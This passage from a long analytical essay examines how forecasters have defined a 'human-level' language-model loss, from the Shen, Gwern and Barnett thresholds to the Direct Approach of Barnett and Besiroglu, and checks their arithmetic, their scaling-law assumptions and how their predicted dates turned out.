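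Barnett answered that a language model is formally a probability distribution over whole sequences of text. Predicting one token at a time is only a convenient way to train it, so performance on long sequences is the more natural test. Shah pointed out that this doesn't help people, because the log-probability of a sequence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log P(whole text) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2, given token 1) + log P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) + …

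In the invented example, the model's loss is 2.2 bits per token and the person's is 3.0. Over a text of 1,000 tokens, the totals are 2,200 and 3,000 bits, so the model gives the whole text a probability 2^800 times as high as the person does. This ratio grows with the length of the text.

Barnett then clarified that the comparison should run the other way, by having a human expert and a model each write an article and measuring how probable each article is under the true distribution of articles that people write. The expert's article will be fairly probable because a person wrote it. The model's article will be extremely improbable if it loses its thread in a way no human author would. Barnett thought this showed that people are better at producing long sequences, even though they are worse at predicting the next token. Losing the thread has little effect on a next-token score because most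 tokens are predictable without much grasp of long-range coherence.

Loss measures how unlikely human text is under the model, while Barnett's measure is how unlikely the model's text would be as human text. The model that reserves 1% of its probability for nonsense has a very good loss, with a penalty of only 2.9 bits over 200 tokens. It fails completely on Barnett's measure, because 87% of those passages contain a token that no human writer would have put there. Barnett is therefore right that a model with a low loss can still produce text that people would never write.

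The second quantity is also incomplete, because it doesn't penalize a person for missing things that others write. Someone who always writes "tea" does well on it, even without knowing that half of all writers choose "coffee", because "tea" is a normal thing to write. Shah objected on these grounds that Barnett was describing how well people generate text, whereas language modeling concerns the whole distribution. Being better than a model at writing Rohin Shah's articles doesn't make Shah better at modeling the internet. Barnett conceded that a person's loss over whole sequences would probably be very high, since people wouldn't even think of some kinds of text that exist.

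Barnett's fallback was a narrower distribution, such as all books or even just Shah's articles, since nobody has to model the whole internet. Barnett expected the models of 2022 to beat Shah at predicting the next character of Shah's articles but lose at producing whole ones. Shah replied that this makes the contest pointless, because a person is by definition the best possible performer at producing what that person produces, so no AI could ever be superhuman at it. The problem is milder when one person competes against a model to write like the whole population, because no individual writes like everybody, but Shah still considered this a bad test. Shah didn't expect to pass it if the judge could learn over time, because the judge would come to recognize quirks in Shah's style and notice aspects of internet writing that Shah couldn't mimic.

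Barnett's quantity also can't be calculated directly, because nobody has the true distribution. A new article, whether by a person or a model, almost never appears word for word in an existing collection of text, so counting how often it appears there would give either one a probability of zero. Scoring the articles with another language model would favor the model's article, as Barnett noted, because the scoring model is likely to miss the same lapses in coherence. So Barnett used human judges instead. Shah proposed asking a person to continue a passage many times and counting how often the continuation matches the real one. Long continuations would almost never match, and single-token continuations would be the original guessing game again.

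Chan and Shah show that scoring longer units of text doesn't make people better predictors, and that "write what humans write" is a poor definition of a task at which machines might surpass humans. Barnett shows that prediction scores can miss failures any reader would notice. Shah agreed that people mostly care about abilities such as writing novels, and objected only to calling them language modeling. Little dispute remained about the facts of GPT-2 and its human competitors, which show that average loss can rank a person and a model in the opposite order from the ability someone wants to measure.

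## Which loss values have forecasters called human-level, and do they hold up?

Between 2017 and 2021, several forecasters picked a loss value they called human-level and estimated when models would reach it. The values came from ratings of computer-written sentences, a guess that people make half as much error as GPT-3, and the bottom of Shannon's range, and none is a loss that anyone measured in a person.

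### Perplexity 12: a curve through weak models

Xiaoyu Shen and colleagues estimated how far the language models of 2017 were from human performance. They asked people to rate human-written and model-written sentences from 0 ("clearly inhuman") to 3 ("clearly human"), and calculated a human judgment score for each source by dividing its number of 3s by its number of 0s. They fitted a cubic curve to the models' scores and perplexities and extrapolated it to the score of the human sentences, which gave a perplexity of 12. They concluded that models needed 10 to 20 more years of research, until 2027 to 2037.

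The curve had to be extended far beyond its data. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that the best model in the fit was a small LSTM, an older type of neural network than the one behind GPT. A cubic has four adjustable numbers and can bend almost anywhere outside the range of the points it was fitted to. Shen's team also warned that the extrapolation was unreliable.

Another problem, which a reader raised in an online discussion of the paper, is that the target score depends on how often raters mistake human sentences for inhuman ones. Raters called eight human sentences clearly human for every one they called clearly inhuman, so the models had to reach a score of 8. If the raters had made half as many of these mistakes, the target would have been 16 and the estimated human perplexity lower, even though nobody would have written or predicted any better. If they had made none, the score would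 have been infinite. The reader concluded that the method would then give people a perplexity of 1, as if they could predict every word with certainty.

The perplexity of 12 also applies only to the One Billion Word benchmark, a collection of news sentences in shuffled order. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes OpenAI's complaint that the shuffling removes all long-range structure, which makes the text harder to predict than an ordinary article. GPT-2 had a perplexity of about 43 on the benchmark. In *What will the state-of-the-art language modelling performance on One Billion Word be* (2021), the forecasting website Metaculus ran a contest to predict the best result anyone would reach by January 2022. The answer was 20.25, still well above 12.

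Shen's figure is a task-equivalent loss for a modest task, writing single sentences that raters accept. In 2020 the number was presented as the perplexity of humans themselves. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave a talk on GPT-3 to the research company Numenta on July 1, 2020, announced in *Numenta Research Meeting* (Omohundro, 2020). One slide listed perplexities of 35.8 for GPT-2, 20.5 for GPT-3 and 12 for humans. People probably repeated the comparison because it made it seem that one more step of the same size would be enough. The loss fell by 0.80 bits per word from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and the gap between GPT-3 and "humans" was another 0.77.

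That reading treats the slide's perplexity of 12 as human prediction loss. At 5.3 characters per word, a perplexity of 12 is 0.68 bits per character. The best human result in any of the letter experiments was above 1.2 bits per character, so 12 could not be a human score for guessing text.

### Perplexity 1 to 2 on LAMBADA

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, includes a table comparing the model with humans. On LAMBADA, the missing-word test, it lists human perplexity as "~1–2" and GPT-2's as 8.6. For five collections of running text, including the Penn Treebank and WikiText-103, the human entry is "unknown", so OpenAI evidently had no human value for the task GPT-2 was trained on.

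A perplexity between 1 and 2 means that people typically give the right word a probability between 50% and 100%. That is plausible for LAMBADA, which includes a passage only if two people independently supplied the right word. But any predictor would have a lower perplexity on words selected because it gets them right. GPT-2 would also have a perplexity near 1 if it were tested only on words that it predicts correctly with high probability.

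The range is too wide to serve as a threshold. According to Gwern's summary of the results, GPT-3 had a perplexity of 3.0 on LAMBADA with no examples in its prompt and 1.92 with a few solved examples, so whether it had reached human level depended on the prompt.

A participant in the same online discussions pointed out that LAMBADA's missing words depend little on an author's stylistic habits, so a good score there is probably better evidence of comprehension than a good score on a random web page. That is a reason to use LAMBADA as a test of reading, but it doesn't supply a human value for loss in general.

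### Half of GPT-3's loss

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, published the most explicit calculation in 2020. The essay mainly argues that the last reductions in loss are the most valuable. Using made-up but realistic numbers, Gwern describes a model whose loss starts at 8 bits per character and falls as it learns letter frequencies (about 5 bits), then spelling (3 to 4), then how to write sentences that make sense (about 2). Between 1 and 2 bits, it sounds human for a few sentences. Gwern writes that people can get closer to 0.7, and that the remaining gap reflects what the model has yet to learn about causality, common sense and theory of mind.

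Abilities such as tracking a character's gender account for very little of the loss. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream," a model that has no idea whether Janelle is "he" or "she" adds 1 bit of loss at that word. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is 0.014 bits per character. Gwern estimates that subtler failures, such as a story character being dead ten sentences after being alive, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. If that is right, a human-level threshold would have to be accurate to about four decimal places, whereas Shannon's range is 0.7 bits wide.

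To estimate when models would close the gap, Gwern needed a human loss on WebText, the web pages that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and found none. The available comparisons were Shen's 12 and OpenAI's 1 to 2. From these Gwern guessed that GPT-3 had about twice the error of a person. GPT-3's loss was 1.73 nats per token, so the human loss would be about 0.86. The rest follows from the scaling law that OpenAI had fitted to the GPT-3 models:

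L = 2.57 · C^(−0.048)

Here C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. One such unit is a day's work for a machine that does 10^15 calculations a second, and GPT-3 took 3,640 of them. If a model has x times GPT-3's compute, then:

2.57 · (3640x)^(−0.048) = 0.86

(3640x)^0.048 = 2.57/0.86 = 2.99

3640x = 2.99^(1/0.048), or about 8 billion

x = about 2.2 million

Gwern then used the factor of 2.2 million to estimate two dates. The first assumed that the compute of the largest training runs would keep doubling every 3.4 months. Gwern counted 22 doublings, which take a little over six years, and arrived at 2027. (The factor is closer to 21 doublings, which gives 2026.) The second assumed that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance would keep halving every 16 months. Such a model would cost around $10 trillion at 2020 prices, and 14 halvings would bring that down to about $1 billion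 by 2038. Gwern called the extrapolation irresponsible and added that most people expected the compute trend to break down soon.

The exponent is the weak point because 1/0.048 is about 21, so the required compute changes with roughly the 21st power of the target. The table shows the same formula's results for other targets.

| Assumed human loss, nats per token | Where the value comes from | Compute needed (GPT-3 = 1) |
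| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.77 | 10% below Gwern's guess | 20 million |
| 0.86 | half of GPT-3's loss | 2.2 million |
| 0.95 | 10% above Gwern's guess | 300,000 |
| 1.04 | half of GPT-3's perplexity | 40,000 |
| 1.94 | 0.7 bits per character, from the same essay | 0.1 |

A guess of "about twice" is too rough to pin down the target loss to within 10%. A target 10% lower takes 9 times the compute, which on the cost trend moves the forecast from 2038 to about 2042. A target 10% higher takes about one-seventh of the compute, which moves it to about 2034.

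The fourth row matters because the figures behind "about twice" are perplexities. Halving a perplexity lowers the loss by 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. That takes the loss from 1.73 to 1.04, and the compute needed falls to about a fiftieth of Gwern's figure. The essay doesn't explain why the loss should be halved instead.

GPT-3 had already beaten the human value in the last row. At four characters per token, 0.7 bits per character is 1.94 nats per token, and GPT-3's loss was 1.73, or about 0.62 bits per character. DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) agrees closely with this conversion. It lists GPT-3 at 0.624 bits per byte on OpenWebText2, a newer collection of web pages, and a byte of English text is nearly always one character. The essay that gives this human value also gives one that would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to reach.

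The lower value, 0.86 nats per token, is almost certainly too low for any predictor. It equals about 0.3 bits per character, half of Shannon's lower bound on the entropy of English. Gwern's formula can reach it only because it has no term for the entropy of text. With enough compute, the predicted loss falls to zero, which would mean that all text is perfectly predictable.

A mix-up of units also makes GPT-3's improvement in loss look larger than it was. Gwern writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the 3.3 is in bits (the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of 10) and the 1.73 is in nats. GPT-2's loss was 2.3 nats, so the real drop was 25%. If anything, this strengthens Gwern's broader point, because GPT-3's new abilities came with a smaller drop in loss than Gwern calculated.

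Another forecaster objected that GPT models' loss on LAMBADA was falling much faster with size than their loss on general text. The forecaster estimated that, if progress continued as before, models might match people on tests like LAMBADA after about 10^27 calculations, or 3,000 times GPT-3's compute. If LAMBADA scores improved only as fast as general prediction, the figure would be about 10^30, close to Gwern's estimate.

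### Shannon's 0.6 bits as the finish line

In a 2021 forecast, Matthew Barnett used the entropy of text as the human-level loss, defining "human-level" as zero KL divergence between the true distribution of text and the model. He acknowledged that such a model would technically be superhuman, but thought models were approaching even this bar at a steady rate.

Barnett took 0.6 bits per character as the human-level value, the bottom of the 0.6 to 1.3 range that Shannon estimated by counting guesses. The top of the range couldn't serve as a target because GPT-3 had already beaten it. At 5.6 characters per word, 1.3 bits per character is a word-level perplexity of about 155, and GPT-3 had reached 20.5 on the Penn Treebank. Barnett noted this and found it unsurprising, because people shouldn't be expected to be good at guessing the next character.

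The forecast covered eight benchmarks with at least five record-setting papers each, one of them from 2020 or later. For each benchmark, Barnett drew a straight line through the record losses over time and found when it would cross 0.6. One method used a single data point for each new record, and the other used the record as it stood every 14 days, which gives more weight to long stretches without progress.

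| Benchmark | One point per record | One point every 14 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WikiText-103 | November 2021 | September 2022 |
| text8 | March 2022 | March 2025 |
| WikiText-2 | June 2022 | October 2024 |
| enwik8 | June 2022 | February 2023 |
| Hutter Prize | June 2022 | March 2025 |
| Penn Treebank, by word | July 2024 | September 2024 |
| One Billion Word | January 2029 | April 2027 |
| Penn Treebank, by character | November 2034 | April 2035 |

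With one point per record, the median date is June 2022 and the mean is December 2024. The other column counts the same records differently and gives a median of about December 2024 and a mean of about January 2026. The two medians are two and a half years apart.

The first five benchmarks in the table all consist of Wikipedia text, and in the first column they reach the threshold within eight months of one another. The other three reach it in 2024, 2029 and 2034. The median of June 2022 therefore mainly reflects Wikipedia, and it would be later if the list included fewer versions of it. The Penn Treebank appears twice, with dates ten years apart, although both versions are the same text with the same entropy. The gap must come from which models people trained and submitted for each version.

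Barnett reported that moving the target anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8 bits changed the result by a few years at most. In Gwern's formula, lowering the target from 0.8 to 0.4 bits would multiply the required compute by nearly 2 million. The forecasts differ so much because a straight line over time assumes that loss keeps falling at its past speed, however much compute that takes. The line also has no lower limit, so it passes 0.6 and 0.4 and eventually reaches zero.

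Barnett listed most of the other weaknesses. The 0.6 came from one biography, not from the benchmarks. Users had submitted the records, so the list was incomplete. Some record-holders had trained on extra data, and a straight line may be the wrong curve to fit. Barnett also said that the forecast didn't fully reflect personal belief, but Barnett would have been surprised if a better analysis had moved the date by more than 20 years.

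The most serious problem is probably the use of a single target for all eight benchmarks, because a model's loss varies widely with the type of text. *Scaling Language Models* lists GPT-3 at 0.62 bits per byte on web pages, 0.78 and 0.80 on two collections of books, 0.98 on Hacker News discussions and 1.37 on generated mathematics problems. With a threshold of 0.7, GPT-3 would count as better than human on web pages and worse on books, but nobody has shown that human losses vary in the same way.

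### What happens with a measured human loss

None of the values above agrees with the experiments in which people actually predicted text. In bits per character, at four characters per token and 5.3 per word, they compare as follows:

| Value | Bits per character | What it is | Forecast date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shen and colleagues, perplexity 12 | 0.68 | task-equivalent loss for single sentences | 2027–2037 |
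| Gwern, half of GPT-3's loss | 0.3 | guess at human prediction loss | 2027 or 2038 |
| Gwern, main text | 0.7 | human prediction loss, as the essay states it | none |
| Barnett | 0.6 | text entropy | 2022 (median), 2024 (mean) |
| Letter-guessing and betting experiments | 1.2 and above | human prediction loss, measured | before 2019 |

By February 2019, models had reached a lower loss than any measured for humans, though the humans were tested on different texts. OpenAI's 2019 table gives results on text8, which is Wikipedia text reduced to letters and spaces, like the text in the human experiments. The record before GPT-2 was 1.08 bits per character, and GPT-2 lowered it to 0.98.

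Gwern's formula leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that people's loss on web text equals that of the largest GPT-2, about 2.3 nats per token. This is generous, since people did worse than much smaller models in the token game. The formula then requires 10 petaflop/s-days, less than 1/300 of GPT-3's compute. With the 1.41 bits per character of Ren and colleagues' ordinary participants, it gives about 14 seconds on a machine that does 10^15 calculations a second. Nobody fitted the formula to models that small, so the 14-second figure means little, but no reasonable correction would put the date of human-level loss in the future.

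Gwern quotes a 2011 paper in which Ronan Collobert and colleagues noted that simple n-gram models were only about 0.2 bits per character behind people, and asked whether a machine could learn the nature of the world from that difference. Models closed the gap within a decade, but GPT-2, which had closed it, still wrote about fires burning under water.

### Reject the threshold, or reject what it was supposed to show

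A forecaster can avoid this problem by arguing that human prediction loss was never the right target. Barnett's forecast aimed at text entropy instead, and in 2023 Barnett replaced that target with one that depends on whether a judge can tell model text from human text. But "human-level" then no longer describes how well people predict. It describes perfect prediction or good writing, and the forecaster must explain why a model that reaches that particular loss should have the abilities in question.

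Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, drew a different conclusion in *Where is human level on text prediction gpts task*. Kokotajlo wondered where a person would fall on GPT-3's loss curves, and worried that predicting internet text might be "HLAGI-complete", meaning that only a human-level general intelligence could do it as well as a human. If so, models following the trend at the time would reach general intelligence at about GPT-4, 5 or 6. But if GPT-3 already predicted better than people, the hypothesis was false. In that case, even GPT-6 and GPT-7 might have massive blind spots, and Kokotajlo's forecast for human-level AI would move somewhat later.

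People who replied disagreed about whether GPT-3 had passed human performance. One person converted its loss to 0.62 bits per character, which is below a published human range of 0.65 to 1.10, and judged GPT-3 to be probably well above human level. Gwern thought the comparisons mixed different texts and that GPT-3 was still substantially worse than humans. Results from the token game later showed that Gwern was wrong about GPT-3's performance.

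There was less disagreement about the reasoning. One reply explained that pretraining rests on the idea that language draws on logic, causal reasoning and knowledge of the world, so a model must learn these about as well as people to match them at prediction. A model that matched people at prediction without learning these would refute that claim. It would have made up the difference on easier parts of the text, for example by memorizing quotations and stock phrases. One of the reasons for doubt in Gwern's essay is that a model might keep getting better at surface patterns and facts without learning to reason.

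This is roughly what happened with GPT-2, so the claim in this form is false. But Kokotajlo's conclusion goes further than the evidence. The fact that people predict text poorly removes one reason to expect general ability at a particular point on the loss curve. It doesn't show that general ability requires a much lower loss, or that it would fail to appear as loss kept falling. Abilities such as writing a coherent article could appear at any loss between GPT-2's and the entropy of text.

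Learning that models had already matched people at prediction gave forecasters good reason to choose a later date for human-level AI if they had expected the two to happen at exactly the same time. It gave them little reason to change a forecast based on other evidence. One participant took this latter view and wouldn't have inferred much from models outperforming people, since a model can benefit from superhuman memory or from studying an author's vocabulary.

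### How the dates turned out

Barnett's median date for human-level language models, June 2022, was too early. In the 2022 debate about the token game, Barnett argued that the best models of the time would probably lose coherence when writing a whole article, which suggests they had not reached human level by June.

The trend line for WikiText-103 did badly too. It projected that models would reach 0.6 bits per character in November 2021, which is a perplexity of about 9 or 10 at 5.3 to 5.6 characters per word. In a 2021 contest, Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the best perplexity on WikiText-103 by February 2023, which turned out to be 14.8. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Metaculus excluded models trained on extra data, while Barnett's records included some of them. The contest's forecasters slightly underestimated progress on both WikiText-103 and One Billion Word, for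 which they expected perplexities of 15.5 and 21.4.

The mean date of December 2024 looks much better, since by then chatbots could write coherent essays on almost any subject. In Metaculus' *When will a language model be developed that, when tested, yields approximately human-level output?* (2021), 36 forecasters reached a similar date without choosing a loss value. Their median was June 2024, with half of their probability between May 2023 and February 2027. However, Barnett's mean is weak support for the 0.6, because it averages dates from 2021 to 2034 and no benchmark line gave a date within five months of it. The chatbots of 2024 had also gone through further training, and base-model loss doesn't measure its effects.

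Shen's 10 to 20 years were too long for the task Shen's team measured. GPT-2 was already writing mostly fluent single sentences in 2019.

Gwern's forecast of 2027 was roughly right as a date for human-level ability in fields such as programming and mathematics, where leading models already do professional-level work. But the loss threshold and the compute estimate behind it were wrong. The estimate was about 7 × 10^29 operations, which would take a million chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, about 22 years. Models gained these abilities with far less compute, through better data, better designs and reinforcement learning.

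Kokotajlo's inference has held up less well. It implied that later GPT models would remain badly incompetent at important things, but most of the weaknesses people had in mind in 2020, such as arithmetic and commonsense reasoning, have shrunk greatly. It is hard to tell from the loss curves alone whether falling loss or later training caused the improvement, because the curves cover only the base models.

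## Can a threshold rest on telling model text from human text?

Barnett's 2021 forecast used the entropy of text as its target loss, which no amount of compute can reach under a scaling law with an entropy term. Barnett later described this as an error of omission and proposed a target slightly above the entropy. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, worked out how far above the entropy the target should be. Under their method, the Direct Approach, a model is good enough when an expert judge can't tell its text from human text over the length of a whole job.

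The method depends on how well people can recognize a model's writing, which is a different ability from predicting tokens and might be much easier to measure. A critic on an online forum pointed out that people are probably worse at predicting tokens than any GPT model, and asked why a loss value should then indicate human-level reasoning. Barnett answered that the approach has "almost nothing to do with human-level abilities to predict tokens".

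### How much text a judge needs

The reducible loss, the part of a model's loss above the text entropy, is also the rate at which an ideal judge reading human text gathers evidence that a person, not the model, wrote it. The judge knows how probable each token is in human writing and how probable it is for the model. A token with a probability of 2% in human writing and 1% for the model doubles the odds that a person wrote the text. The evidence from that token is the logarithm of the ratio, 0.69 nats, and the judge adds these values up over the text. Some tokens are evidence for the model, but over human text the average per token equals the reducible loss.

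The judge starts with even odds and stops on reaching 90% confidence in either answer. That means odds of 9 to 1, or ln 9 = 2.20 nats of evidence. But a judge who stops at 90% is wrong one time in ten, and in those cases the evidence has moved 2.20 nats in the wrong direction. The average evidence at the stopping point is therefore:

0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats

Dividing this by the evidence per token gives the average number of tokens the judge reads:

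tokens = 1.76 / reducible loss

An ideal judge therefore detects a model with a reducible loss of 0.01 nats per token after about 176 tokens. Halving the reducible loss doubles the number of tokens needed.

Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the number of samples a judge needs to tell its output from a human's. For example, if a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a chess program from another grandmaster, the program must play about as well as a grandmaster, because most games end well before 250 moves. Their main example of a job is writing a scientific paper, because they expect AI to transform the economy by automating science. To pass for human over a 5,000-token paper, a model needs a reducible loss of 1.76/5,000, or about 0.00035 nats per token.

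Real judges miss most of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu add a slowdown factor, which is how many times more text a person needs than the ideal judge. If people need ten times as much, a reducible loss of 0.0035 is low enough for the same paper.

The calculation treats tokens as independent, although each one depends on the text before it. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore assume that language is stationary and ergodic, meaning roughly that its statistics never drift and that any long enough text is a fair sample of all texts. They acknowledge that this is only an approximation. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, who reviewed the work for them in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), called the approach elegant and thought the assumption reasonable, but wondered whether it holds for texts that contain new scientific discoveries.

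### From the judge to an amount of compute

To turn the reducible loss into compute, Barnett and Besiroglu used the Chinchilla formula, a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had fitted in 2022 to more than 400 models:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.339 + 410.7 / D^0.285

L is the loss in nats per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. As the model and its training data grow, the two fractions shrink and L approaches 1.69. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) puts the reducible loss, which is the sum of the two fractions, at about 1,070/C^0.154, where C is the number of calculations in the training run and the developer divides them between N and D as well as possible. By this formula, 100 times as much compute roughly halves the reducible loss, which only doubles the length over which a model can pass for human.

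The table shows the compute needed for a 5,000-token paper, rounded to the nearest power of ten. The last column uses a corrected version of the formula, which this section returns to later. For comparison, Liu puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10^25 calculations.

| Slowdown factor | Reducible loss needed (nats per token) | Compute, original formula | Compute, corrected formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
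| 1 (ideal judge) | 0.00035 | 10^42 | 10^39 |
| 10 | 0.0035 | 10^35 | 10^33 |
| 50 | 0.018 | 10^31 | 10^29 |
| 250 | 0.088 | 10^26 | 10^25 |

The slowdown factor therefore affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. The original formula's answer changes by nine orders of magnitude if a judge needs 250 times as much text as the ideal judge instead of 10 times as much.

Barnett and Besiroglu averaged estimates from members of Epoch AI, the research institute where both worked. The resulting 70% ranges were about 10 to 289 for the slowdown factor and about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the length over which a model must pass as human. The middle values are a slowdown of 53 and a length of about 21,000 tokens, or roughly four papers. Together they require a reducible loss of about 0.0044 nats and about 10^35 calculations. Barnett's own estimate was 10^30 to 10^35 calculations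 with the algorithms of 2022, and he thought 10^40 was a reasonable hard upper limit.

The resulting distribution was so wide that it included amounts of compute that developers had already used. An early version of the calculation gave a 12% chance that transformative AI (AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) already existed. This was slightly more than the chance that it would arrive by 2027. Barnett thought this was not too bad for a model built from first principles. In the published report, Barnett and Besiroglu lowered the probability of amounts of compute up to about 10^25 calculations and somewhat above that.

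Epoch AI then published an interactive model that combines the compute requirement with projections of spending, chip prices and better algorithms. It gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029. The early version's median was around 2041. Part of the difference comes from an adjustment Epoch AI made because the method gives an upper bound. It moved every estimate two-sevenths of the way toward 10^25 on a logarithmic scale, which reduced 10^35 by a factor of about 700, to about 10^32. The direction of this adjustment makes sense, but its size is a judgment call. Epoch AI said the output illustrates what an extrapolation predicts and isn't the authors' overall view.

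Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, tried other values in the interactive model in 2024. When its researchers changed the slowdown and the length in ways that seemed plausible to them, the median moved several decades later. Changes in the other direction made little difference. The earliest median they could get was 2025, because the model is built on the assumption that the training runs of 2023 did not produce transformative AI.

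### How quickly do people spot a model?

The forecast still depends on human ability through the slowdown factor, which measures how well people judge whether text came from a model or a human, whereas token-guessing tests measure how well they predict text. A tenfold error in the slowdown factor makes the original formula's compute estimate wrong by a factor of about 3 million.

Barnett first estimated the slowdown from impressions of Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained according to its formula. By that formula, Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.22 nats, so an ideal judge would detect its text after about 8 tokens. A person would need about 80 tokens, the length of a tweet, if the slowdown were 10, and about 400, the length of a short blog post, if it were 50. Someone who thinks Chinchilla can write a coherent tweet but not a coherent blog post would therefore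 put the slowdown between 10 and 50. A reader of the proposal did the same with ChatGPT and arrived at 25 to 75.

This shortcut checks whether the model's text is coherent instead of whether a judge can tell it from human text, and coherent text can still have a recognizable style. The estimate is also circular, because it uses Chinchilla's reducible loss, which comes from the same formula the estimate is supposed to feed into.

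Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown. Volunteers would read a text one word at a time, pressing a key for each new word, and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. They would earn rewards for stopping early and for being right 90% of the time. The slowdown is the number of words they needed divided by the number an ideal judge would need. Repeating the experiment with several models would test whether the slowdown is really constant.

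Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Liu points out that the ideal judge has to know how probable a text is in human writing, which no one can calculate for a phrase that appears in no collection of text. Liu proposes using two language models, or one model with two settings, as the two possible writers. The probabilities they give a text are known exactly, so the ideal judge's performance is too. But a slowdown measured that way might not carry over to telling a model from a person.

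Liu also seems to have made the only data-based estimate of the slowdown. In the 2023 online game "Human or Not?", players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Each side wrote about 30 to 50 tokens, and players guessed right 60–70% of the time. Liu treated this as 0.41 to 0.85 nats of evidence, or 0.01 to 0.03 nats per token. The Chinchilla formula gives GPT-4, one of the models in the game, a reducible loss of about 0.14 nats per token, so an ideal judge should have learned 5 to 14 times as much from the same text.

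The true slowdown factor is probably higher, because Liu's 0.41 to 0.85 nats are the final log odds, with no deduction for the cases in which players were wrong. The rule that turned 90% confidence into 1.76 nats gives only 0.08 to 0.34 nats for accuracies of 60–70%, which would mean a slowdown of roughly 12 to 84. That range is closer to the result of Epoch AI's poll, but neither range is very reliable. The game used several models, and the developers of most of them hadn't published enough information to estimate their loss. GPT-4 had also been trained further before it chatted with anyone, so the reducible loss of its base model doesn't describe the text that players read.

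The game's results are also hard to explain by a slowdown alone. Suppose a judge weighs all the evidence correctly but updates only a tenth as much as it warrants. This judge will take longer to become confident but will lean toward the right answer just as often as an ideal judge, because dividing all the evidence by ten never changes which side it favors. After 40 tokens at 0.14 nats each, both judges would be right about 95% of the time if forced to choose. Players were right only 60–70% of the time, so they must have missed or misread evidence.

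Sempere had made a similar objection before the game's results came out. A judge who was merely slow could notice the slowness and correct for it, so people probably also mistake some of the evidence for one side for evidence for the other. Barnett and Besiroglu offer a second description that fits the game better, in which the judge notices only a fraction of the evidence. Noticing 2% of it lengthens the average reading time as much as a 50-fold slowdown does.

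That fraction can hardly be the same for every model. The model in the earlier example predicts perfectly except that it puts 1% of its probability on nonsense. Its reducible loss is 0.01 nats per token, so by the formula an ideal judge needs 176 tokens and a person with a slowdown of 10 needs 1,760. But a nonsensical token appears after 100 tokens on average, and a person notices it immediately. Sempere described a similar case, a model that is nearly indistinguishable from people most of the time but occasionally makes an obvious mistake, as image generators did when they drew malformed hands. At the other extreme, a model might use "however" slightly too often, which an ideal judge would eventually detect but most people never would. Two models with the same reducible loss can therefore produce text that passes for human over very different lengths.

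### A margin smaller than the uncertainty

For a judge ten times slower than ideal, the Direct Approach seems to give forecasters a human-level loss of 1.6969 nats per token, which is the formula's constant of 1.6934 plus 0.0035 for the judge's slowness. The uncertainty in the constant is much larger than 0.0035.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, including Barnett, tried to reproduce the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they read the size, compute and loss of 245 models from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart. After dropping five outliers, they got a constant of 1.817 with a standard error of 0.03. With the outliers, they got 1.89. The 1.817 figure differs from the old constant by 35 times the margin of 0.0035, and its standard error is nearly nine times the margin. They could read the colors only to within about 0.01 nats, which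 is about three times the margin.

Hoffmann and colleagues had stopped the fitting procedure too early, as one of their lead authors confirmed. This also explained their narrow error bars, which would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed the problem with an independent reading of the chart, which put the uncertainty of one exponent at more than 40 times the reported value. Besiroglu and colleagues also found that rounding an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. That adds about 0.04 nats to the predicted loss, more than ten times the margin.

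The compute estimate uses only the two terms that shrink, but the constant still affects it because a fit determines all five numbers together. If the constant goes up, the other terms must fall faster to match the same data. The corrected formula therefore lowers the estimate from about 10^35 calculations to about 10^33 for a judge with a slowdown of 10. When Convergence Analysis put the corrected numbers into Epoch AI's original code, the forecast arrival dates also moved earlier.

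More data of the same kind might not settle the matter. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed, and looked for other versions of the formula that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit. At 300 times the largest training compute in the data, these versions differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. The Direct Approach extrapolates much further. Training Hoffmann's largest models took at most about 5 × 10^22 calculations, and a target of 10^35 is more than a trillion times that.

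*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes that at large enough scale the constant dominates the formula and the other terms stop mattering for training decisions. The Direct Approach depends on those other terms. Sempere called the constant a "dangling parameter" because it can only be estimated through the other four, and alluded to how four parameters can fit almost anything. Sempere expected most of the forecast's uncertainty to come from whether scaling laws continue to hold.

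The constant may not be the entropy of text. One forum critic argued that it is only the loss that one type of model would reach with unlimited size and data, and that another type would have a different limit. Barnett agreed that this limit might differ from the entropy, for example because models can use only a limited amount of preceding text, but argued that the two should coincide for a sufficiently flexible type of model. If the limit for a real type of model were 0.1 nats above the true entropy, an ideal judge would detect even an infinitely large model after about 18 tokens, and the compute estimate would be meaningless.

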